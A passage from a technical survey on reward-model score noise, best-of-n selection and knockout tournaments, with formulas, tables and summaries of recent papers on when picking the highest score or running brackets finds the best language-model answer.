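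They also trained a language model with each of the four reward models, using two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and tested the results on three benchmarks. Grouped scores did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one case, training on GRM's raw scores lowered accuracy on a math benchmark from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on its grouped scores lowered it only to 45.9%. A difference of one standard deviation is weak evidence with three runs per setting, and all the experiments started from the same language model. But the results suggest that learning from some of the fine differences between reward scores is harmful.

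### Reward models that return a distribution

Several recent reward models return a distribution of possible scores for each response. This lets them represent disagreement between raters directly. A Bradley-Terry model can express it only by shrinking the score gap, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Their own model gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

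P(i preferred to j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²))

Comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, since doubling all of them leaves every preference probability the same. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. Its mean and standard deviation must then both be 1. If the first chance were 69%, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2.

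The method beat the alternatives it was tested against on four datasets where raters disagreed, including when it was used for best-of-n. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and language model judges, so part of the improvement may come from the information in those labels rather than from modeling the variance.

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two groups of raters with opposing preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* instead draws many possible rewards for each response. These samples form several clusters more often when human ratings are polarized.

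*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a collection of reward functions, chosen so that the share scoring A above B matches the share of raters who prefer A. This doesn't require knowing which raters belong to which group. Such a collection can closely match the win rates for the three responses that no single set of scores could fit. If half of the functions rank A above B above C, and the rest are evenly divided among all six possible orders, each of the three win rates is 75%, close to the true 74%, 74% and 75%.

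The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 that a response could get. It treats the ratings of two responses, A and B, as independent and calculates the chance that A beats B as the probability that A's rating is higher. This leaves out ties, so if both responses are certain to get a 7, each has a zero chance of winning. A developer who wants a preference probability would have to split the probability of a tie evenly between A and B.

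On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.6%, which fell to 5.2% when training also used labels for good, normal and bad responses. The same language model without reward training had an ECE of 26.7%. That comparison doesn't show that a distribution is better calibrated than a Bradley-Terry score. The ECE here also measures calibration on the three quality levels rather than on preferences between pairs.

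A distribution can also matter when the goal is a high average reward rather than the most wins. In an example from *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 51% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but its average score is about 0.31.

Most of these distributions describe disagreement between raters, because that is what training fits them to, so they needn't reveal the score noise.

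## What happens when best-of-n picks the highest noisy score?

The highest-scoring response may be the best one, or one that the reward model badly overrates. A larger sample is more likely to contain both a very good response and a badly overrated one. Which of them gets the highest score depends on the score noise, especially on how often very large errors occur.

### Gaussian score noise

Suppose the possible responses to a prompt have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s, and each score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with standard deviation τ. The correlation between score and reward is then

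ρ = s / √(s² + τ²)

A developer can't observe τ, but *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that in this model, pairwise accuracy p determines ρ. For any two responses, the reward difference and the score difference are both normal with mean zero, and the correlation between them is again ρ. After rescaling, we can write them as X and ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal draws. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences have opposite signs only when it falls in one of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. The reward model therefore misranks a pair with probability arccos(ρ)/π, and

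p = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The gain from selection follows from the same correlation. A response whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected reward ρsz above average. If e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, then

expected gain from best-of-n = ρ s e_n

Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd improves when they breed from the best animals.

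| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Gain from best-of-8, in units of s | Gain from best-of-100, in units of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.51 |

Because e_n is never more than √(2 log n), extra candidates are a poor substitute for a more accurate judge. In the paper's comparison, a judge with an accuracy of 0.615 needs 907 candidates to match what a judge with an accuracy of 0.794 gets from 8. The lower accuracy is about what a general-purpose language model achieved on the paper's program pairs, and the higher is ForeCritic's.

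The formula also implies that, on average, a share ρ² of the winner's lead in score over the typical response reflects higher reward, and the rest is noise. This share is an eighth for the less accurate judge and 64% for the other, and it doesn't depend on n.

Pairwise accuracy is usually measured against raters' verdicts, which are noisy, so plugging it into the formula understates ρ. Suppose the raters' noise is normal and independent of the model's errors, and raters label 78% of pairs correctly. By the same formula, the reward they perceive has a correlation of 0.77 with the true reward. If the model agrees with 65% of their verdicts, the formula gives its correlation with the perceived reward as 0.45. Dividing by 0.77 gives ρ = 0.59, which means the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly.

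### Gumbel score noise

If the noise on each score is Gumbel with scale β, then by Luce's formula best-of-n returns each response with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's true reward. This is the same as soft selection on the true rewards with temperature β. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, rank job candidates this way and mostly study the case of one "superstar" among otherwise equally good candidates.

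Take eight answers, one of which is 2β better than the other seven, which are equal. The strong answer wins 88% of single comparisons. With Gumbel noise, its chance of getting the highest score is

e² / (e² + 7) = 0.514

Reversed Gumbel noise gives the same 88% in single comparisons, but now the strong answer gets the highest score when its alarm clock rings last. Its clock rings at a rate of e⁻² = 0.135, and each of the seven weak answers' clocks rings at a rate of 1. If the strong clock and k weak clocks have not yet rung, the next to ring is a weak one with probability k/(k + 0.135). The strong answer gets the highest score with probability 0.713, the product of these probabilities for k = 7 down to k = 1.

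| Equal rivals, each 2β worse | Gumbel noise | Gaussian noise, scaled to match the pairs | Reversed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

If seven equally weak answers have Gumbel noise in their scores, the highest of those scores behaves like a single one shifted up by β log 7, or 1.95β. This almost cancels the strong answer's lead. With 99 weak answers the shift is 4.6β, so at least one of them almost always outscores the strong answer. If the noise is reversed Gumbel instead, its right tail is short, so weak answers rarely get a positive error large enough to outscore the strong one.

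### Three kinds of tail

In practice, a larger n brings more strong answers as well as more weak ones. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how the winner's average reward changes as n grows, assuming that the true reward has a maximum and that each score is the true reward plus an independent error.

Suppose a response has an extremely high score. Either its reward is high and its error is large, or its reward is low and its error is even larger. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how quickly larger errors become less likely. If f(t) is the probability density of an error of size t, Gui and colleagues measure this by

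ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log f(t)

A response whose reward is one unit lower needs an error one unit larger to reach the same score. For large errors, this makes it less likely by a factor of about exp(ψ). There are three cases:

- If ψ grows without limit, as it does for Gaussian noise, only the highest reward remains a plausible explanation for an extreme score. The winner's average reward approaches the maximum.
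- If ψ levels off at a constant λ, as it does for errors with exponential tails, each reward level keeps some probability, weighted by exp(λr). The winner's average reward approaches a "tilted mean", the average of r·exp(λr) divided by the average of exp(λr). This is above the ordinary average but below the maximum.
- If ψ falls to zero, an extreme score says almost nothing about the reward, because one more unit of error costs almost nothing. This is the case for heavy tails such as those of Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with more extreme draws than the normal. The winner's average reward falls back to that of a random response.

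Under Gaussian noise, the winner's reward can approach the maximum very slowly as the number of candidates n grows. If the rewards are spread evenly up to their maximum and the noise has standard deviation σ, the winner falls short of that maximum by about σ/√(2 log n) for large n. This shortfall is 0.27σ for a thousand candidates and still 0.19σ for a million. If the noise has exactly exponential tails, the winner's average reward plateaus much sooner, and adding candidates after that doesn't help.

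When the noise has heavy tails, there is a best n. Student's t noise has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. For a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, Gui and colleagues calculated a best n of 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. The size of the noise had little effect on the best n, but it did affect how high the reward peaked.

### Same comparisons, different limits

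Gui and colleagues don't discuss Gumbel noise, but applying their theorem to it is simple. What follows is a derivation from the theorem rather than a result in their paper. For Gumbel noise and reversed Gumbel noise,

ψ(t) = (1 − exp(−t/β))/β and ψ(t) = (exp(t/β) − 1)/β

The first expression levels off at 1/β, so under Gumbel noise the winner's average reward levels off at the tilted mean with λ = 1/β. Luce's formula gives the same limit, because a winner drawn from a very large pool with probability proportional to exp(r/β) has this tilted mean as its average reward. The second expression grows without bound, so under reversed Gumbel noise the winner's average reward approaches the maximum.

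Suppose one in eight of a language model's possible answers is strong, and the rest are all 2β worse. With Gumbel noise, best-of-64 returns a strong answer 50% of the time, and increasing n can't raise this above 51%. With reversed Gumbel noise, best-of-64 returns a strong answer 98% of the time, and this approaches 100% as n grows. We therefore can't determine the limit for large n from pairwise data alone.

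Pairwise data rule out the third case if comparisons follow the logistic rule exactly and the noise terms are independent with the same distribution. At least half the time, the noise on the second response is at or below its median. When it is, a very large error on the first response produces a noise difference almost as large, so single errors can be at most about twice as likely as differences to be extreme. The differences are logistic and have exponential tails, so the single errors can't have tails heavier than exponential. If ψ has a limit, that limit is at least 1/β, so Gumbel noise gives the lowest large-n limit of any noise that fits the logistic rule.

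Real data are too coarse to confirm that the logistic rule holds so far out in the tails. By Yellott's theorem, choices among three or more responses could show whether the noise in raters' impressions is Gumbel, but a reward model's errors could still have a different distribution or depend on the reward.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

Gui and colleagues also use an identity, known from earlier work, that makes no assumption about how the errors arise. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by score, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at position u, where u = 0 is the bottom of the ranking and u = 1 the top. A candidate at position u gets the highest score if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the average reward of the winner is

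V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

with u going from 0 to 1. The scores enter only through the ranking. With n = 64, almost half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, and with n = 2 only 2% does. A reward model could rank the other 99% perfectly and still be a bad guide for best-of-64.

If Q rises throughout, so that higher-scoring responses are always better on average, adding candidates never hurts. Gui and colleagues prove that V can't change direction more often than Q does. They also show that, for independent errors, Q rises for every distribution of rewards if and only if the logarithm of the error density is concave, which means that ψ never decreases. Gaussian, Gumbel and reversed Gumbel noise all meet this condition, so independent noise of these kinds can't explain the falling gold rewards that Gao and colleagues measured.

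The identity also shows why tests at small n can miss the problem. Suppose the top 0.1% of scores all belong to terrible responses. Best-of-10 returns one of them 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Or suppose one response in 10,000 gets an error from a heavy-tailed distribution. This changes the average reward of best-of-100 by at most 1% of the range of rewards, but as n grows without limit, it brings the average reward back to that of a random response. So even if the average reward rises up to some n, it may not keep rising beyond it.

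### When bad answers have noisier scores

So far, the noise has had the same distribution for every response. Gui and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise is no longer safe if its standard deviation depends on the true reward. As n grows, the winner's reward approaches whichever reward level has the noisiest scores. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up choosing them.

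Suppose half of a language model's answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 81% of the time.

| Number of candidates | Chance that the highest-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 8 | 72% |
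| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

A score of 3 is four standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only three for wrong answers. Wrong answers are therefore more common among very high scores. Pairwise accuracy depends mostly on ordinary scores, so it does not reveal this.

In simulations, Gui and colleagues made the noise about seven times as large for the worst responses as for the best. They tested six correlations between score and reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. In four cases, the average reward peaked at an n between 4 and 32 and then fell. One of these four models had a rank accuracy of 83%. In the worst case, best-of-512 did worse than picking a response at random. With the two highest correlations, the average reward didn't start to fall until n exceeded 512.

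There is some reason to expect uneven noise in real reward models because, as shown earlier, estimation error is largest for responses far better or far worse than everything raters compared them with. But this unevenness affects both ends of the reward range. Gui and colleagues tested noise proportional to the size of the reward, with average responses at zero, and found no decline for evenly spread or normally distributed rewards. When the noise is equally large at both ends, best-of-n favors the best responses over the worst because their rewards are higher.

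### Right and wrong answers as competing groups

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) also divides answers into two groups, here correct and wrong answers to questions with a definite right answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the top-scoring correct answer scores higher than the top-scoring wrong one. As n grows, the chance of success approaches 1, 0 or a value in between, depending on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail.

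Whether accuracy rises or falls when going from one candidate to two depends on whether a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. As n grows, accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls when correct answers win most pairs but wrong answers have the heavier tail.

If both groups have normally distributed scores with different standard deviations, the group with the larger standard deviation wins in the end. When correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread, the highest scores in the two groups draw level at roughly

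n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. In the table above, n* is 7.4, a little past the actual peak at 5.

This account agrees with Gui and colleagues' where the two overlap, but they start from different assumptions. In their main theorem, Gui and colleagues assume a single error distribution for all responses, so heavy tails always bring the average reward back to that of a random response. Yano and colleagues let correct and incorrect answers have differently shaped distributions, so a heavy tail can be harmless or even helpful if it belongs to the correct answers.

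Yano and colleagues expect the in-between limit to be very rare, because with normal distributions it requires both groups to have identical scores. That expectation seems to rely too much on the normal distribution. If both groups have Gumbel noise of the same scale, their highest scores rise at the same rate, so the in-between limit occurs regardless of the correct answers' lead, as with the 51% plateau in the earlier example. Other errors with exponential tails have the same effect.

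### Evidence from real reward models

Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 1,819 math problems and had four reward models score them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in the share of correct choices as n rose to 256. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, did show a decline when it saw only the answers. On the harder set of problems, its share of correct choices was highest at n = 4 and 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and replaced each question with a placeholder, so the change in format seems to have mattered more than the missing question.

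Another test used a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses had a smaller share of correct ones than the whole pool. All six were on the same set of Python programming problems. For two of the reward models, best-of-32 returned a correct program about 17 percentage points less often than a random choice would. The wrong programs near the top were longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and documentation.

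These failures also showed up in ordinary metrics. In the six combinations, the reward models' rank accuracy was between 39% and 54%, at best slightly better than chance. Across all 65 combinations, low rank accuracy predicted where a cap on n would help almost as well as the researchers' own measure of the top scores did. In the six failing combinations, a cap chosen on half the prompts raised accuracy on the other half by an average of 9 points compared with always using 32 candidates.

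The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs, so a reward model's score noise is not fixed. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

Yano and colleagues sampled much further into the tail, scoring 10,000 responses to each problem with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, the wrong answers also had the larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-n must fail in those cases once n is large enough.

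Yet average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 for most of the reward models. With a Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems where more sampling hurt, it fell from 16% to 5%. These results are compatible because n* is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. For this model's scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reported means and variances give an n* of about 120. On harder problems answered by a weaker language model, the two variances were 19 and 20, and n* is astronomically large.

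The researchers used the formula to decide when to stop sampling. Since a system has no labels showing which answers are correct, they fitted two normal distributions to the scores and assumed the one with the higher mean belonged to the correct answers. With the same Skywork model, this saved 28% of the samples at n = 8,192 and barely changed overall accuracy. It raised accuracy from 5% to 9% on the problems where sampling hurt.

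Their data also give evidence about the shape of the noise. A Gumbel distribution has a skewness of 1.14, a normal distribution 0 and a reversed Gumbel −1.14. On GSM8K, the scores of correct answers had a skewness between −1.0 and −1.6 for five of the six reward models, so the long tail was on the left. On the harder problems with the weaker language model, skewness was close to zero for both groups. For one reward model in that setting, a normal distribution passed a standard test of fit for 47% of the sets of correct answers, a skewed normal for 74% and a Gumbel for 9%.

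This is evidence against adding Gumbel noise to scores merely because raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule. But correct answers also differ in true quality, such as in how clearly they explain the solution, so this isn't evidence that score noise is reversed Gumbel. A test of fit also depends mainly on ordinary scores rather than the extreme ones that determine best-of-n results.

### When more candidates don't settle the answer

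If the success rate plateaus below 100%, best-of-n can still be right on one batch and wrong on the next, however large n is, because a different overrated response may score highest each time. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a math benchmark. A small language model answered one question correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-n did better, but its success rate stayed below 80% even for large n. On about 175 of 500 questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

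Their remedy is to run best-of-n many times and return the most common final answer. To avoid generating new responses for each run, they draw many small random subsets from one batch, take the highest-scoring response in each, and count the final answers. This works if the correct answer is the most likely winner, even if it wins less than half the time. In the example with eight answers and Gumbel noise, the strong answer wins 51% of the time and each weak one 7%, so the strong answer would almost certainly be the most common winner over many independent runs.

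Rakhsha and colleagues found that voting beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. Voting requires final answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also can't help when the reward model consistently prefers the same wrong answer, because that answer wins the vote too.

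## When does a knockout tournament choose differently from the highest score?

If fixed scores decide the matches, a knockout tournament always returns the same response as best-of-n, because the highest-scoring candidate wins every match it plays. This is true for any bracket, even if the scores are inaccurate. In the blue-sky example, answer B has the highest score although A is better, so B wins the tournament.

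The same is true of a round robin, in which every candidate meets every other, because the top scorer wins all n − 1 of its matches. A tournament can choose differently only if one fixed score per candidate can't reproduce the judge's verdicts. This happens if the judge's noise is drawn anew in each match, if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if it makes mistakes about particular pairs.

### Fresh noise in every match

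Suppose a language model judges each match, and its verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry rule with independent noise every time. As before, one of the n candidates is 2β better than its equal rivals and beats each of them with probability p = 0.88. If n is a power of two, it has to win log₂(n) matches in a row, so

P(strong candidate wins the bracket) = p^(log₂ n)

Suppose one candidate's true reward is 2 higher than that of the others, which are all equal. If each match is an independent Bradley-Terry comparison, the strong candidate wins a knockout tournament with probability 0.68 among 8 candidates and 0.47 among 64. If each candidate instead gets a single score with standard Gumbel noise, best-of-n picks the strong one with probability 0.51 among 8 candidates and 0.10 among 64.

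This comparison makes the bracket look better than it is, because the bracket uses more noisy judgments. Each match adds fresh noise to two candidates, so the seven matches between 8 candidates contain 14 noisy judgments, compared with 8 when the judge scores each candidate once. The winner is judged three times, and the four first-round losers are judged once each. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) uses the extra judgments directly by having the judge score both answers in every match and averaging each answer's scores over all its matches.

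A fairer comparison is between the tournament and a judge that scores candidates repeatedly, with fresh noise each time. The judge could score every candidate twice and return the one with the highest average. Or it could score every candidate once, drop the lower half, score the survivors again, and continue until one is left. The second method uses exactly as many evaluations as a bracket, if each match counts as two.

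| Method, with Gumbel noise on every look | Looks, n = 8 | Strong candidate wins | Looks, n = 64 | Strong candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score each | 8 | 0.51 | 64 | 0.10 |
| Average of two scores each | 16 | 0.72 | 128 | 0.26 |
| Knockout bracket | 14 | 0.68 | 126 | 0.47 |
| Score, drop the lower half, repeat | 14 | 0.80 | 126 | 0.77 |

With 64 candidates, the bracket does much better than averaging two scores per candidate, because it evaluates the candidates still in contention more often. Rescoring the survivors each round has the same advantage, and it also compares each score with every other score in the round instead of with one opponent's. So if the judge evaluates a response as accurately alone as side by side with another, rescoring the survivors is a better use of a noisy judge than holding matches. Neither averaging two scores nor rescoring the survivors helps with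 a typical reward model, which gives the same response the same score every time.

### Does the format matter?

A system could also scan the candidates one at a time, keeping a current champion and comparing it with the next candidate in line. This takes n − 1 comparisons too. If the order is random, the strong candidate may be last in line and need only one win, or it may be first or second and need n − 1. For 8 candidates, its chance is

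(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵ + p⁶ + 2p⁷)/8 = 0.60

For 64 candidates it is only 0.12, hardly better than one noisy score each.

Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, study formats that fix the number of matches in each round and draw the players at random from the candidates still in. If matches follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the best candidate wins in any such format with at least the probability given by Luce's formula, which is also its chance of scoring highest when each candidate gets one score with Gumbel noise. They prove this by tracking the best candidate's share of the survivors' total strength. On average, this share never falls from one round to the next. It ends at 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if it doesn't, so the chance of winning is at least the starting share, which is the probability from Luce's formula.

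Adler and colleagues also identify the best and worst formats when one candidate is stronger and the rest are equal. The best is the balanced format, which has just enough first-round matches to reduce the field to a power of two, then has every remaining candidate play in every round. The worst has one match per round, with both players drawn afresh each time, and gives the stronger candidate a 0.65 chance of winning among 8 candidates and a 0.40 chance among 64. The scan gives it an even lower chance in this example because the scan's champion has to keep playing.

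They conjecture that these two formats are also the best and worst when the rivals differ in strength. The simpler rule of pairing off everyone whenever the number of players is even does not always maximize the best player's chance of winning. With six players of strengths 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, it gives the best player a 44.1% chance, against 44.2% for the balanced format.

Another of their results is that when the rivals differ and p is a candidate's average win rate against them, p^(log₂ n) is only an upper limit on the candidate's chance of winning the bracket, because opponents in later rounds tend to be stronger. With the four blue-sky answers and a judge that adds fresh noise to the true rewards, answer A beats a random opponent 86% of the time, which limits its chance of winning to 75%. Its actual chance is 69%, rising to 76% if A meets the false answer D in the first round and falling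 to 65% if it meets B or C.

### When more candidates means more good ones

In the examples with one strong candidate, a larger n only adds rivals. But a larger sample usually contains more good answers as well. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyze this case. Let x be the probability that a candidate in a given round is correct, and let p be the probability that the judge picks the correct answer over an incorrect one. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates are, or if exactly one is and the judge picks it. The probability in the next round is therefore

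x² + 2x(1 − x)p = x + (2p − 1)x(1 − x)

This is larger than x whenever p is above one half, so the probability rises in every round and approaches 1.

Suppose that one in eight answers is strong and the rest are 2β worse, as in an earlier example. The probability that a surviving answer is strong rises from 12.5% to 21%, 33%, 50%, 69%, 86% and 95% over the six rounds of a 64-candidate bracket. Choosing the highest of one Gumbel-noised score per candidate would pick a strong answer at most 51% of the time, however many candidates there were. The tournament avoids this limit because the judge's errors are independent from match to match, so an answer that wins one match through a lucky error needs another to win the next.

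Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for judges that repeat each comparison K times and take the majority. If the language model produces a correct answer with probability g, then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − g)^n + ⌈log₂ n⌉ exp(−2K(p − ½)²)

The first term is the probability that the sample contains no correct answer. The second adds up one correct answer's chances of losing each match in the bracket. With g = 0.2, p = 0.7, n = 16 candidates and K = 100 repeats, the bound is 2.9%, nearly all of it from the first term. A run needs at most (K + 1)n calls to a language model, or about 1,600 here.

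The bound requires the judge to be right more than half the time on *every* pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. High average accuracy isn't enough, because a single incorrect answer that the judge prefers to every correct one would void the guarantee.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the knockout's accuracy rose with the number of candidates but stayed well below 100%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 went from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On a subset of the questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B went from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. With 8 candidates and 40 calls, the mixture's knockout also did better than majority voting with 64 candidates and 64 calls. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the knockout with best-of-n using a reward model.

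They then selected the questions on which the judge seemed to be right more than half the time and ran the tournament again. Accuracy on these rose from 55% to 80% before leveling off. The leveling off fits the theory, since the judge's true rate may not be above one half on every selected question. They ran most settings only once and report no error bars. They set the judge's temperature to 0.1, which makes its answers nearly deterministic, so its repeated judgments probably shared many errors.

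### A guarantee for close calls

Chen and colleagues' guarantee is of little use when candidates are nearly equal, because the number of repeats it requires grows without limit as p approaches one half. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, avoid this by accepting any candidate that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with ε = 0.05, an accepted candidate's reward is within 0.2β of the best.

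They need two assumptions. Take A as better than B and B as better than C, and call the amount by which a win probability exceeds one half its lead:

- A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C (strong stochastic transitivity).
- A's lead over C is no larger than those two leads added together (the stochastic triangle inequality).

The Bradley-Terry rule satisfies both. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A beats C 88% of the time, so the leads over 0.5 are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38.

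Their algorithm is a knockout that repeats each comparison more often in later rounds. In each round, the best remaining candidate may be eliminated, but only by one almost as good. By the triangle inequality, the total loss is at most the sum of these small losses, and the algorithm allows a smaller loss in each successive round to keep that sum below ε. The number of repeats per match grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round, or slightly more, but the number of matches halves, so each round uses fewer comparisons than the one before. The tournament needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons to succeed with probability 1 − δ, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Without any assumptions about the win probabilities, the number of comparisons would have to grow as n².

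The constant is large, so for ε = 0.05 and 90% reliability, the algorithm allows about 17,000 comparisons for each first-round match, although it stops early if one candidate is clearly ahead. In simulations, it needed fewer comparisons than the earlier algorithms it was compared with. Under a model that violates the triangle inequality, it returned the best of ten candidates in every run except in the hardest setting, where it returned the second best in 10 of 100 runs.

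Strong stochastic transitivity can fail for ordinary text. In the spelling-mistake example, A's lead over its misspelled copy A′ is 0.48, and A′ is even with the different answer B. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require A's lead over B to be at least 0.48, but it is only 0.02. Falahatgar and colleagues allow for this by letting the larger lead be up to γ times the smaller one, but their bound on the number of comparisons grows as γ². Here γ is 24, so the bound is 576 times as large.

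Scanning the candidates one at a time also works with enough repeats. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a scan that repeats each comparison until one candidate is found to be better. It needs only strong stochastic transitivity, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n.

### When preferences go in circles

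No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al.) finds that any Bradley-Terry reward model does no better than a random guess on such cycles. *BlitzRank* (2026) reports that language models' judgments frequently violate transitivity, so these cycles do occur in practice.

In a knockout, the draw then decides the winner. Add a fourth answer, D, that loses to the other three:

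| First-round matches | Finalists | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and C | C |
| A–C and B–D | C and B | B |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A |

Whichever answer is paired with D in the first round wins the tournament. Repeating each match doesn't help, because the judge picks the same winner every time. A round robin at least reveals the problem, since A, B and C tie with two wins each.

If one of the three is good and the other two are in the cycle only because of the judge's errors, the verdicts don't show which one is good. Dang and Huang (2024), in *Robust Max Selection*, work out how many candidates a system must keep to be sure of including the right one. They assume that k candidates produce arbitrary verdicts and that comparisons among the rest are always correct. The best of the reliable candidates can then lose only to the k unreliable ones. At most 2k + 1 candidates can have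 k losses or fewer: the k unreliable ones and the top k + 1 of the rest. Keeping the 2k + 1 candidates with the fewest losses is therefore always enough, and Dang and Huang prove that no smaller number is. If even one candidate is unreliable, the system must keep three, so no method that returns a single response can guarantee the right one.

Even without a cycle, different tournaments can favor different answers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish the Condorcet winner, which beats every rival more than half the time, from the Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry rule these are the same candidate. They differ in an example from Chen and colleagues, where a language model produces a correct answer A 20% of the time, a wrong answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer C 60%. A beats each of the others with probability 0.6, but B beats C with probability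 0.9. Averaged over the pool, A wins 58% of its matches and B wins 72%.

A knockout with enough repeats returns A, but a large round robin returns B because B gets many easy wins over C. This pattern can't occur under the Bradley-Terry rule, which would require A to beat C 93% of the time.

In a second example, A is the correct answer. The judge prefers B to A with probability 0.6, prefers A to C with probability 0.9, and is evenly split between B and C. A has the highest average, at 72%, so the round robin picks it, but a knockout with many repeats eliminates A whenever it meets B.

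### Errors that repetition can't remove

If a judge misreads the difference between two particular answers, it may give the same wrong verdict every time. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) studies errors that are independent from pair to pair but fixed for each pair. If the errors were instead drawn anew each time, repeating each comparison on the order of log n times and taking the majority would be enough to sort a list of n items perfectly, with high probability. Repeating a comparison doesn't help when errors are persistent, and no algorithm can then reliably sort the list. Some item will usually end up at least on the order of log n places from its correct position.

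Comparing other pairs is a better response to such errors. The algorithm in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) replaces any further comparison between x and y with comparisons between x and items ranked close to y. A round robin also compares each item with many opponents, so one mistaken verdict matters less.

In the earlier example, one of the 8 candidates is 2β better than the other seven, which are equally good. If errors are persistent, repeating a comparison always gives the same verdict. That verdict has a 12% chance of being wrong when the strong candidate is compared with a rival, and is equally likely to favor either candidate when two rivals are compared.

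| Method | Comparisons | Strong candidate wins, fresh errors | Strong candidate wins, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one comparison per match | 7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Knockout, best of three per match | 21 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Round robin, one comparison per pair | 28 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Repeating matches in a knockout is better than adding opponents if the judge's errors vary each time it compares the same pair. If the errors persist, only new opponents help. A developer can find out which case applies by having the judge compare the same pairs several times.

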